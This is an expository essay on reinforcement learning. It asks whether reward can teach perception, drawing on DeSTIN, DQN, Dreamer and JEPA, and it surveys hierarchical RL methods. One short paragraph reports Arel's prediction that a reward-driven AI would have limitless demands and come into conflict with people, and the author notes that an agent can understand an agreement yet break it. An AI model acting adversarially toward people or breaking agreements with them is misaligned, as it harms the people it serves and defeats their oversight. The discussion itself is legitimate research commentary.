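There are about 10^17,000 possible grey images of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 shades, so an RL agent that works from images depends on layered perception to apply what it learns from one image to others. The reward that already trains the agent's actions might also teach the layers which features to extract, or they might learn this through prediction or a similar search for regularities in the data. The claim that RL is sufficient for human-level AI looks much stronger if reward alone can teach perception.

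### Arel's two modules

Itamar Arel, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, assigned perception and action to separate learning systems. In the conference tutorial *A Reinforcement Learning Perspective on AGI*, Arel (2009) pointed out that textbook RL gives the agent its current state, while a real-world agent gets only partial observations and has to infer the state. Arel defined a state as a consistent internal representation of regularities in the environment, so the same internal signal should appear every time the agent encounters a car, for example. The tutorial's design used a model to predict the next observations, an "actor" to choose actions and a "critic" to estimate their value.

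Wang and Goertzel (2012), in *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a simpler version from Arel's chapter in the book. It has one module for perception and one for action, which learn in different ways but work together, directed by RL. Arel's *Reward-Driven Learning and the Threat of an Adversarial Artificial General Intelligence Singularity* justifies the perception module by what the mathematician Richard Bellman called the curse of dimensionality. Ten sensors with ten settings each have 10 billion possible combinations, and an eleventh sensor raises that to 100 billion. The case for the action module rests on evidence that animals learn from reward. Arel's *Reward Driven Learning and the Risk of an Adversarial Artificial General Intelligence* also counts signals that the brain generates for itself as rewards.

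Arel, Rose and Coop (2009), in *DeSTIN*, introduced the group's perception system, DeSTIN (Deep Spatio-Temporal Inference Network). Young and Arel (2013), in *Recurrent Online Clustering as a Spatio-Temporal Feature Extractor in DeSTIN*, describe a version with 21 units in three layers. Each of the 16 units in the bottom layer receives a patch of 4 by 4 points and keeps 32 typical patterns. When a new patch arrives, the unit moves one pattern, usually the closest, slightly towards it. It then calculates how well each pattern fits, as a set of beliefs that add up to 1. If there were only two patterns, at squared distances of 1 and 4 from the patch, the beliefs would be 0.8 and 0.2. The higher layers learn typical patterns in the beliefs of the layer below. Each unit also receives its own previous beliefs as input, so it can learn sequences as well as single patches.

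DeSTIN learned all this without reward or labels. The group tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. *Deep spatiotemporal feature learning with application to image classification* (Karnowski, Arel and Rose, 2010) reported 97.98% accuracy, and Young and Arel raised this to 98.71%, or 129 mistakes on the 10,000 test digits. DeSTIN supplied only the features, and 11 other neural networks, trained with labels, used them to identify the digits. The result was good but not exceptional, since Dan Cireşan and colleagues had reached 99.77% in 2012 with networks trained entirely with labels.

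In another experiment, Young and Arel gave the system pairs of sequences that differed only in their first element, then checked whether a classifier could use the system's final beliefs to tell the two sequences apart. Accuracy fell steeply as the sequences got longer. They expected this, because the system had no guidance about how long to remember anything. A reward could in principle provide that guidance by penalizing forgetting.

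The group also expected ordinary computers to be too slow. In *On the Impact of Approximate Computation in an Analog DeSTIN Architecture* (2014), Young, Lu and colleagues called conventional digital processors impractical for large-scale deep learning. Lu, Young and colleagues built an analog chip that learned without labels but had only seven units, described in *A 1 TOPS/W Analog Deep Machine-Learning Engine With Floating-Gate Storage* (2015). By then other researchers were training much larger networks on graphics processors, which are digital.

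Goodrich (2015) studied the action half without DeSTIN's features in *Neuron Clustering for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Supervised and Reinforcement Learning*, a dissertation that Arel supervised. The agents played the video game Pong using five numbers from the game's memory: the height of the paddle, and the position and velocity of the ball. Even though they did not have to learn perception, ordinary networks failed to learn the game. Goodrich attributed this to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new situations overwrites what a network learned from old ones. A network that used different neurons for different situations scored about 20.5 out of a possible 21 points. These experiments tested the two halves of Arel's design separately, so they are weak evidence that combining the halves could lead to human-level AI.

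Arel left the university in 2013, according to SpeechTEK's *Connect with Itamar Arel* (2019), and later ran Apprente, whose software took spoken restaurant orders. McDonald's agreed to buy Apprente for use in its drive-through restaurants, according to Globes' *McDonald's buys voice AI co Apprente*.

Arel also predicted that a reward-driven AI allowed to evolve would inevitably come into conflict with people. Such an agent would come to expect any reward it received regularly and would need more to be equally satisfied, so its demands would have no limit. William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, replied in a commentary in Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012). He accepted that general AI was coming but pointed out that people also try to increase their well-being and have developed ways to limit the resulting dangers. He argued that people could negotiate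 with a truly general AI because it would have to understand our language and reason consciously, perhaps through an explicit system for representing knowledge.

This reply is also relevant to the architecture, because it treats language and explicit reasoning as necessary, and perception and reward might not provide them. Language models have since shown that neural networks can learn to use language and reason in it without the kind of explicit system Rapaport described. His point about negotiation is less convincing, because an agent can understand an agreement and still break it.

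### How a deep Q-network learns to see

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind removed the separate perception stage. Earlier researchers had trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then reconstructs them, and then applied RL to the compressed images, which is close to Arel's division of labour. Mnih and colleagues instead trained a single network, which they called a deep Q-network (DQN), to choose joystick actions directly from screen images, hoping it would learn the features that matter for that choice.

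The network estimates Q(s,a), the return to expect after taking action a in situation s. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The program shrinks the last four screens to grey images of 84 by 84 points and stacks them, which makes movement detectable.
2. The first layer passes 16 small filters over the stack, and the second passes 32 filters over the results. A third layer combines everything into 256 numbers.
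3. The output layer gives one estimate for each joystick action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except that it sometimes acts at random. It always does so at the start of training, and one time in ten later on.
4. The program stores the screens, the action, the reward and the next screens in a replay memory, which holds the million most recent frames.
5. It draws 32 stored steps at random and adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error on them.

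For one stored step, the error, or loss, is

L(θ) = [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′;θ⁻) − Q(s,a;θ)]²

Here θ stands for the network's current weights and θ⁻ for the weights used to calculate the target. The loss is the temporal-difference error again, squared and applied to actions. Suppose the network's estimate for moving left is 2. The agent moves left, earns 1 point, and arrives in a situation where the highest estimate for any action is 3. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97. The network's estimate was too low by 1.97, so the loss is 1.97², or about 3.9.

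The program calculates how much each weight in every layer contributed to this error and changes them all slightly. No one labels the ball for the network. Suppose two screens differ only in the position of the ball, and only one leads to a lost point. A network that ignores the ball has to give both screens the same value, so it will be wrong about at least one. Filters that detect the ball reduce the error, so training strengthens them.

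The replay memory keeps this process stable. Successive screens are nearly identical, and the agent's policy determines which ones it sees. If the network currently rates moving left highest, most new examples will come from the left side of the screen, and learning from them in order could create a feedback loop. Drawing steps at random from the memory mixes old and new experience and lets the network learn from the same step several times.

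The target network addresses a different problem, which is that the network calculates its own targets. Raising one estimate can raise the target for the next, and errors can feed on themselves. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, the group's 2015 paper in *Nature*, therefore used a frozen copy of the network for the targets and updated it only once every 10,000 training updates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes replay and the frozen copy as the two innovations that stabilised learning. The 2015 paper tested each of them in shorter training runs, and also replaced the deep network with a single linear layer:

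| Version | Breakout score | Seaquest score |
|---|---|---|
| Replay and target network | 317 | 2,894 |
| Replay only | 241 | 823 |
| Target network only | 10 | 1,003 |
| Neither | 3 | 276 |
| Both, with a linear layer instead of the deep network | 3 | 657 |

The last row is good evidence for layered perception. With the same reward and training method, an agent without layers learned almost nothing about Breakout.

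### What the scores showed

The 2013 version of DQN played seven games for the Atari 2600, a console from the late 1970s. The best earlier learning programs in the comparison used hand-designed features and treated each of the console's 128 colours separately, which often amounts to labelling the objects. DQN had to find the objects itself, and it still beat these programs on every game. The human scores come from an expert player after about two hours of play on each game.

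| Game | Random play | Best earlier learner | DQN (2013) | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

Mnih and colleagues attributed the poor results on the last three games to the need for long-term strategies. The agent also still relied on some of its designers' knowledge. It normally chose an action on every fourth frame, but this made the blinking lasers in Space Invaders invisible, so the designers changed it to every third frame for that game.

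The 2015 version used a larger network on 49 games. It beat the best earlier RL methods on 43 of them and reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29. It needed about 38 days' worth of play for each game, while the tester had practised for about two hours. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the tester already knew how to see and had a lifetime of experience with moving objects. But the benefit of that prior experience is also an argument against learning perception from the reward in each new task.

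DQN's perception was also narrow. DQN used the same design for every game, but *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on one game could not play another well. This is a natural result of learning only from reward, since features useful in Seaquest do not help a network trained on Pong.

When rewards are very rare, an agent that learns perception from reward has almost nothing to learn from. DQN scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb ladders and avoid a skull to reach the first key. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) made substantial progress on this game by starting the agent from points that human players had reached. The agent still learned from pixels and reward, but people had done much of the exploration.

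DQN therefore shows that reward can teach some perception. It shows much less about whether reward could teach an agent to interpret ordinary scenes, which contain far more kinds of objects than an Atari screen and rarely come with a score.

### How much a reward can teach

Yann LeCun, who helped invent the convolutional network (the type of layered network used in DQN), has argued for years that reward should play only a small part. In *Deep Learning*, LeCun (2008) asked what could train a network as deep as the brain's visual system, and named supervised and unsupervised learning as the options. In a 2016 lecture he compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the cake itself, supervised learning as the icing, and RL as the cherry on top. He later changed "unsupervised" to "self-supervised".

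LeCun roughly estimated how much information each kind of feedback provides. An RL agent gets a few bits, and only on some of its attempts. A label provides between 10 and 10,000 bits per example, and a system that has to predict missing parts of a video can get millions. LeCun reasoned that a large network needs the richer source because it has so many weights to set. Even the 2013 DQN, which was tiny by modern standards, had about 680,000 weights.

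The count shows why learning from reward alone is slow, but it doesn't measure how useful the information is. An uncompressed 84-by-84 grey image contains about 56,000 bits, yet a Pong player needs only the positions and speeds of a ball and two paddles. Most of what a video predictor learns might be irrelevant to any particular task. DQN also computes an error signal at every step, even when the reward is zero, because it compares successive estimates of future reward. But all the information about what is good or bad in those estimates comes originally from rewards, so comparing them spreads the feedback over more steps without adding to it.

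### Adding prediction to reward

Researchers tested the argument by giving RL agents extra tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) trained an agent called UNREAL to navigate three-dimensional mazes. While the agent learned from the maze's reward, the same network also learned to predict from recent frames whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero, and learned how to change the pixels in each part of the screen as much as possible. UNREAL learned about ten times faster on average than the same kind of agent without the extra tasks and reached 87% of expert human performance.

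This supports LeCun's view that the main reward provides too little information, but only partly supports prediction as the remedy. Learning to change pixels is itself an RL task with an artificial reward. When Jaderberg and colleagues made the network reconstruct its input images instead, the agent learned faster at first but ended up with worse scores. They suspected that too much of the network's training had gone into reconstructing parts of the image that had nothing to do with reward.

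Later work got better results from predicting features instead of pixels. Schwarzer and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, had an agent predict its own internal description of the next few screens. After two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human scores on seven, and its median score was 55% higher than the best earlier method's. A year later, EfficientZero added a similar task to the game-playing program MuZero and passed the human median after the same two hours. These agents also had other improvements over DQN, so prediction doesn't explain all of the fall in playing time from 38 days to two hours.

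Some of the gain may not need prediction. In 2020 Michael Laskin, Aravind Srinivas and Pieter Abbeel reported large improvements from CURL, in which an agent learns to recognise two differently cropped copies of the same image as a pair. In the same year, Laskin and several colleagues showed that an ordinary RL agent trained on cropped and altered images, without the matching task, could do better than CURL. The altered images gave the agent more varied examples to learn from through reward. In that comparison, cropping alone could produce the effect that had been credited to the matching task.

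### Learning inside a world model

In UNREAL, prediction improves perception, but the agent still has to try actions in the real environment to learn their value. An agent with a world model can also practice inside the model. When DQN was new, Wernsdorfer and Schmid noted in *Grounding Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Models for Knowledge Transfer* (2014) that researchers had so far combined deep learning only with RL methods that lack a world model. They wanted agents to build their own layered descriptions of the environment.

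They used a corridor as an example to explain the benefit. An agent that receives its map coordinates has to start learning again when the corridor gets longer, because the new coordinates are unfamiliar. An agent that receives only its immediate surroundings can apply what it already knows, since the new stretch looks like the old one. The disadvantage is that different places may look identical, so the agent needs a memory to tell them apart.

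Dreamer, a series of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues began in 2019, learns a world model with this kind of memory. At each step, an encoder turns the current image into a compact description, which the model combines with a running memory of what has happened so far. The model learns to use the result to reconstruct the image, predict the reward and predict whether the episode will continue. It can also run without images because it learns to predict the next compact description before the next image arrives. Training reduces the difference between this prediction and the description the encoder then produces.

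Dreamer trains its policy in simulation, starting from a recorded situation. The policy proposes an action, the model predicts the next description and reward, and the process repeats for 15 steps in the third version, DreamerV3. A value function estimates the reward that would come after those steps. Dreamer then makes actions that led to higher predicted returns more likely. Simulating compact descriptions takes much less computation than generating images, and Dreamer can simulate many futures for each real step. From time to time, the agent acts in the real environment to collect new data, which also corrects errors in the model.

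Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues published the DreamerV3 results in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, April 2025). DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes, and did better than specialised methods across them. It was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human examples. A player has to gather wood, make tools, find iron and dig deep underground to reach a diamond. Every DreamerV3 agent trained on this task found one within 100 million steps, about 58 days of play at the game's normal speed.

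The designers made the task easier by marking out the route with rewards for 12 milestones, from the first log to the diamond. They also let the agent break blocks faster than a normal player can. But the milestones did not specify how to find iron or survive underground.

The paper's most relevant experiment tested which training signals shaped Dreamer's perception. In one version, Hafner and colleagues stopped the reward and value predictions from influencing the model's internal descriptions. In another, they stopped image reconstruction from influencing them, which did much more damage. Dreamer therefore learned most of what it perceived from predicting images, although reward still determined what it did. This result from an RL agent is some of the best evidence for LeCun's claim about perception.

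*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), by Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap, went further by training an agent without the real environment. The agent, Dreamer 4, learned a model of Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and then practised only in that model. It had never played the actual game before the test, where it found diamonds in 0.7% of its attempts. That rate is low, but collecting a diamond can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Unlike DreamerV3, Dreamer 4 depended on recordings of people playing to learn what the later stages look like.

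### LeCun's alternative

LeCun wants to keep the world model but remove most of the RL. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which he published in 2022, also rejects Dreamer's reconstruction of images. Nobody can predict how every leaf on a tree will move, and a model that tries to do so wastes effort. His joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts a description of the missing or future part of the data instead:

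error = distance between P(E(x), a) and E(y)

E is an encoder that turns an image or video into a list of numbers, and P is the predictor. The input x is what the system has observed, y is what comes next, and a is the action in between. Because the system compares these lists of numbers, the encoder can leave out details that are impossible to predict.

The encoder could reduce the error to zero by giving every image the same description, but the system would then have learned nothing. Designers call this collapse. They prevent it either by calculating the targets with a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which resembles DQN's target network, or by adding a penalty when the descriptions don't vary enough.

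Such a system acts by planning. A person gives it a goal, such as a photograph of a cup in the right place, and it searches for a sequence of actions after which the predicted description is as close as possible to the description of the goal. It needs no trained policy or reward. LeCun would use RL mainly when a plan fails to produce the predicted result, to correct the world model or the estimate of future costs.

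V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta released in June 2025, is the best-known test of the idea on robots. They trained it to predict descriptions of the hidden parts of more than a million hours of internet video. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor to learn the effects of a robot arm's movements, using less than 62 hours of recordings without rewards or task labels. The system controlled arms in two laboratories from which it had no training data. At each step, it tried many action sequences in the model, kept those that ended closest to the goal and searched again near them. It then carried out the first action of the resulting plan and planned again.

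The arm always reached the target position. It picked up a cup and put it down in the right place in 80% of trials, but grasped a box in only 25%. Planning took about 16 seconds per action. For the longer tasks, people had to provide intermediate photographs, so they had already broken the task into steps. The camera's position also affected the results. V-JEPA 2.1, a successor from March 2026, raised the grasping success rate by 20 percentage points.

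LeWorldModel, which LeCun and a mostly academic team released in the same month, is much smaller, with about 15 million weights. The team trained both its encoder and its predictor directly from pixels in a few hours on a single graphics processor. It plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained encoders and gets competitive results on several simulated control tasks. These tasks, such as pushing a block into position, take far fewer steps than getting a diamond in Minecraft.

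LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, which develops world models. In March 2026 the company announced $1.03 billion in funding, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. It had no product then, and its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, described it as a long-term project that begins with fundamental research. The funding shows that investors take the approach seriously, but the robot results came from Meta.

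### What is worth predicting

Supporters of RL can accept nearly all the evidence for prediction and still object that learning to predict doesn't teach a system what matters. LeCun's architecture leaves out what is unpredictable, even when it is important. It could leave out the result of a dice roll that decides a game and keep a company logo in the corner of the screen, which is perfectly predictable but almost never matters.

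Sobal and colleagues (2022), including LeCun, illustrated the problem in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*. They trained JEPA systems on videos of a dot moving in front of a noisy background, then checked whether the systems' descriptions contained the dot's location. When the noise changed at every step, the systems ignored it and did as well as image reconstruction or better. When the noise stayed the same throughout a video, the systems described the background, because it was the easiest thing to predict, and failed to represent the dot properly.

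Reward can help an agent ignore such distractions. In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) placed ordinary videos behind simulated robots. Their agent learned to represent two images similarly if they led to similar rewards, both immediately and later. It kept working despite the videos, while agents that reconstructed images did much worse. MuZero applies the idea more strictly, since its model predicts only rewards, values and good moves. As with DQN, the weakness is that features selected for one reward may be useless when the goal changes.

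Precup (2022) broadens the reply in *From Reinforcement Learning to AI*. Rewards specify an agent's goals, but RL methods can also learn general knowledge in the form of predictions. The temporal-difference rule works just as well if the designer replaces the reward with another signal, such as a robot's battery level or the pressure on a bumper. In 2011 Sutton and colleagues had a robot learn thousands of such predictions at once. This reduces the contrast between RL and prediction, but a person or another learning process still has to choose the signals.

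LeCun's full design also represents goals, with a built-in cost that measures something like discomfort and a trainable critic that estimates future cost. These closely resemble reward and the value function, except that the system can calculate directly how changing its plan would affect the cost. V-JEPA 2 doesn't yet have either component. A person chooses its goal photograph, and its encoder is fixed before it controls a robot, so it can't learn to detect the edge of the box from a failed grasp.

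## Layered action: learning and choosing multi-step skills

For V-JEPA 2's longer tasks, people divided the job into steps, and the robot only carried out each one. An agent with layered action would divide the job itself. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) point out that people act on several timescales at once, moving their muscles every few milliseconds while also deciding what to have for lunch and planning their careers. Their survey covers hierarchical RL, the branch of reinforcement learning that tries to give agents the same ability.

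Planning only in single steps gets harder as the task gets longer. With four possible actions, there are about a million different ten-step plans and about a trillion twenty-step plans. Errors also build up. If a world model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, its prediction a hundred steps ahead will be right only 37% of the time. If it instead made ten predictions of ten steps each with the same accuracy, all ten would be right 90% of the time, although a ten-step prediction may be harder to get right. An agent without a world model has the problem of the long corridor. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) blames this problem on "flat" methods, which treat a task as one huge search space.

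### Options and their values

The standard way to describe a multi-step skill comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. They call it an option and define it by three components:

- **Start set (I)**: the states in which the agent may begin the option.
- **Policy (π)**: the rule for choosing actions while the option runs.
- **Ending condition (β)**: for each state, the probability that the option ends there.

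An option for opening a door might have a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob. It would end when the door is open, and the agent could start it only where there is a door. Because of the start set and ending condition, the policy has to cover only part of the world. A robot's skill for docking with its charger, for example, doesn't have to cover rooms where the robot can't see the charger. A single action also counts as an option that always ends after one step, so the agent can compare long skills and single actions by the same calculation.

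When an option ends, the agent updates its estimate of the option's value:

Q(s,o) ← Q(s,o) + α[r + γᵏ max{o′} Q(s′,o′) − Q(s,o)]

Here o is the option, s is the state in which it started, s′ is the state in which it ended and k is the number of steps it took. The reward r is the discounted total collected over those steps, r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ. If k is 1, the rule is the ordinary one for a single action. The factor γᵏ discounts the value of s′ more the longer the option takes, so a slow route to a good state is worth less than a quick one.

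In the earlier corridor of a hundred states with a reward of 1 at the end, an agent that already has options that each walk ten steps makes ten decisions per pass instead of a hundred. The reward's effect still moves back one decision per pass, so it reaches the start on the tenth pass. The table uses the same learning rate as before, α = 0.5. Its last row adds two doors at each decision point, one of which ends the walk. For the agent with options, each door leads to a ten-step skill, and only one of the two is right.

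| | Single steps | Ready-made ten-step options |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per pass | 100 | 10 |
| Pass on which the starting value first changes | 100th | 10th |
| Pass on which it gets halfway to its true value | 199th | 19th |
| Chance of getting through by choosing at random | about 1 in 10³⁰ | 1 in 1,024 |

The options don't make the distant reward worth any more. A fading record of recent states can also speed up learning, but only after the agent has reached the reward at least once. The last row of the table shows how much options can help the agent get there the first time.

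Sutton and colleagues tested ready-made options in a small grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where each move went in the wrong direction one time in three. They first had a program plan a route to a goal in one of the hallways. When it planned with single moves, correct values spread by one cell per round of planning, so most cells still had a value of zero after two rounds. When it planned with eight options for walking to a hallway, every cell had an accurate value after two rounds.

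The advantage shrank when the goal was in the middle of a room. The hallway options alone could never complete a plan, because they all end in hallways. When the program could use both options and single moves, its values were nearly correct everywhere by the fourth round. In learning experiments, agents with hallway options reached the goal much sooner, even on their first attempt. But agents with only those options did worse in the long run when the goal was inside a room.

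Sutton and colleagues also showed that an agent need not finish every option it starts. At each step, it can switch if another option has become more valuable. They noted that single actions can ultimately do as well as options. Layered action therefore isn't necessary for good behaviour when the agent can see the environment's full state. The argument for it is that agents without it may take far too long to learn.

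### What people supply and what the agent learns

The main designs differ in how much of the hierarchy people have to provide. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1992) proposed a chain of managers that learn at several scales of space and time. Each manager sets tasks for the sub-managers below it, down to the level that makes single moves. A sub-manager learns what each order means from the rewards that follow. Under a rule called "reward hiding", a manager must reward a sub-manager for obeying even if the order was a mistake. If a manager sends a sub-manager to the east room and the food is in the west room, the sub-manager should still learn that it carried out "go east" correctly. In a simple maze, the system came to explore more efficiently than a learner without a hierarchy.

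Dietterich's MAXQ asks more of the programmer, who writes down a whole hierarchy of subtasks and says when each is complete. The agent then learns how to perform them. MAXQ splits each value into two parts:

Q(task, s, subtask) = V(subtask, s) + C(task, s, subtask)

V is the return expected while the subtask runs, and C is the return expected from then until the larger task is complete. The expected return from driving a taxi to a certain corner is the same whether the taxi is fetching a passenger or delivering one, so the agent can learn V once and use it in both tasks. While driving, it can also ignore facts that don't affect the route, such as whether anyone is in the back seat.

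Dietterich tested MAXQ on a simulated taxi whose moves sometimes went astray and whose passenger sometimes changed destination just after being picked up. MAXQ reached the best policy its hierarchy allowed in about 40,000 steps, roughly half as many as flat learning needed to do equally well. This speedup depended on simplifying the agent's description of the situation for each subtask. When MAXQ could not ignore irrelevant facts, it learned more slowly than the flat agent.

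The hierarchy also limited what the taxi could learn. Once it had set off, it was slow to respond to a new destination, so the flat agent eventually performed better. Dietterich fixed this by gradually allowing the agent to interrupt its subtasks. Leslie Kaelbling's maze shows the same compromise. It has 100 locations, any of which can be the goal, so a flat learner has to store 40,000 values. Kaelbling's method sends the agent through landmarks and stores only 6,070. In Dietterich's example, the route through the landmarks takes 18 moves and the best route takes 10. The agent can shorten its route somewhat by aiming for a new landmark whenever it enters a new region.

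In option-critic, the designer specifies only the number of options. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) shows how small changes to an option's policy and ending condition affect the return on the whole task, so one training process can improve everything together. The agent compares the value of continuing its current option with the value of choosing again. If continuing is worth less, training makes the option more likely to end in that state.

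In the four rooms, the learned options tended to end near doorways, although nobody had told the agent that doorways were useful. When Bacon and colleagues moved the goal after 1,000 episodes, option-critic recovered faster than flat agents. With eight options, it also beat the original DQN's results on three of four Atari games. When given only two options in Seaquest, the agent used one mainly for going up and the other for going down, which is a sensible division but much simpler than a skill such as "rescue the diver".

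Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a two-network agent, h-DQN, on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which DQN had scored zero. The upper network takes the screen as input and picks an object, such as a ladder or the key, as a goal. Each goal is a relation between the character and an object, such as "the character reaches the key". The lower network chooses joystick actions and gets an internal reward when the character reaches the object. The upper network learns from the game's own score.

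After about 2.3 million steps of practice for the lower network and 2 million more for both together, h-DQN scored about 400 points per episode, equivalent to taking the key (100 points) and opening a door (300). The best earlier deep RL system had averaged about 4 points. But h-DQN had a great deal of help, because Kulkarni and colleagues built its object detector by hand. They wrote that to solve the whole game, the agent would also need to discover objects on its own, have a flexible short-term memory and be able to interrupt its skills. *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) took a similar approach in the same room, training the lower level for 2.5 million steps to reach chosen locations before the upper level learned to use the lower one.

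| Design | What people supply | What the agent learns | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feudal RL | The levels of management and the scale of each | What orders to give and how to obey them | Explored a maze more efficiently than a flat learner |
| Options, in the four-room tests | Complete skills | When to use each skill | Planned room by room instead of cell by cell |
| MAXQ | A hierarchy of subtasks and when each is complete | How to perform each subtask and in what order | Learned the taxi task about twice as fast as a flat learner |
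| Option-critic | The number of options | The skills, when they end and when to use them | Beat the original DQN on three of four Atari games |
| h-DQN | An object detector and the form of the goals | How to reach objects and which to choose | About 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge, against DQN's zero |

### Why skills are hard to discover

Option-critic came closest to discovering skills without help, but its options tended to get shorter. If the agent will pick the best available option whenever it chooses again, continuing the current option can never have a higher value than choosing again, because the agent could choose the same option. Training therefore often favors ending an option sooner and never favors prolonging it, so options can shrink to single steps. Bacon and colleagues expected this, since single actions are enough to solve the task.

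To fix this, they added a bonus of 0.01 to the current option's value in the comparison. If continuing is worth 4.995 and the best alternative is worth 5, training will no longer favour a switch. They also suggested penalising the agent for each switch. With either method, the designer decides how long skills should last, which is part of what the agent was supposed to learn.

Options can also become too long. One option can contain a policy for the entire task. If that policy works, the upper level can earn the full reward by choosing that option every time, and the agent then gets no practice with the others. Bonuses for continuing an option and penalties for switching make this outcome more likely. Both failures occur because the reward for a single task is the same whether the agent completes it with 40 one-step options, 4 useful skills or 1 huge option.

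Learning skills is worthwhile when the agent can use them on enough later tasks. If discovering a set of skills takes a million extra steps and they save 50,000 steps on each later task, the agent recovers the extra steps after 20 tasks. Klissarov and colleagues describe the central question for hierarchical RL as whether the benefits outweigh the effort of discovery, and over what period. A poorly chosen hierarchy may never save as many steps as it took to discover. A fixed skill for opening doors saves a robot a lot of learning on ordinary doors, but it doesn't help with one that sticks and has to be pushed and jiggled.

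Researchers also disagree about what makes a skill good. Some methods look for bottlenecks such as doorways, others reward the agent for reaching states it can control or has rarely visited, and Sutton's Oak architecture makes options for reaching features of the world that matter to the agent. Klissarov and colleagues write that it is "still not clear what constitutes good structure". George Konidaris, a coauthor of the survey, has also studied how an agent can build symbols for planning from the skills it has, so a poor set of skills can also hurt its planning.

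Training both levels at once causes another problem. Early in training, the upper level may choose "go to the key" and the lower level may walk into the skull, so the upper level learns that the key is a bad goal. Later the lower level learns to reach the key, but the stored experience still counts against choosing that goal. The usual learning rules assume that the effect of a choice in a given situation doesn't change over time, and here it does. h-DQN reduced the problem by training its lower level first, but this works only if the designer already knows which goals are worth practising.

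### Where the gains of hierarchy came from

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) investigated why hierarchical agents did much better than flat ones on some difficult tasks. In their four tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to get around a U-shaped corridor or push blocks out of the way or to a target. Flat agents made almost no progress. There were two broad explanations for the difference. Hierarchy might make learning easier, because the upper level makes fewer and more meaningful decisions. Or it might improve exploration, because a robot that heads for a distant point covers more ground than one that moves its joints at random.

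To separate these explanations, Nachum and colleagues trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside a hierarchical one. The shadow agent took 30% of its training examples from the hierarchical agent's experience and the rest from its own. It also needed to learn from the rewards of three steps at a time instead of one. With both aids, it did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three of the tasks and slightly worse in the corridor. If hierarchy mainly made learning easier, the shadow agent should still have failed.

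They then removed the hierarchical agent. In one method, a flat agent took turns with another that practised walking to random points. In the other, five flat agents all tried to solve the task, and control switched randomly among them every few steps. Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy came from better exploration, and that flat agents could get that benefit more simply.

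This is strong evidence against the common argument that agents need layered action to pass credit back over long spans, but weaker evidence against layered action in general. The simpler methods still acted in stretches of several steps, and one relied on the researchers' knowledge that positions in space make good goals. They also worked better with separate networks than with one shared network. Nachum and colleagues did not test whether skills learned in one task help in another, which may be the best reason for having skills.

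In *Intelligent problem-solving as integrated hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2022), Eppe, Gumbsch and colleagues describe a New Caledonian crow that used a stick to get a stone out of a tube, then used the stone to release food. The crow had never seen this arrangement and solved it without trial and error. They argue that this kind of problem-solving depends on reusable abstractions of actions and situations, curiosity, and the ability to simulate events mentally. When they surveyed hierarchical RL, they found that researchers had built each of these mechanisms, but only in separate systems. No artificial system had matched the crow outside simple settings such as grid worlds. The survey can't show that a system with all the mechanisms would succeed, since nobody had built one.

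### Language models that plan and delegate

Language models offer a different source of skills. In effect, people have already done much of the skill discovery by writing recipes, manuals and project plans, which divide long tasks into named steps. A model that learns to predict such text also learns many of these divisions, so it can generate "find a sponge, pick it up, bring it to the table" without ever having received a reward for cleaning.

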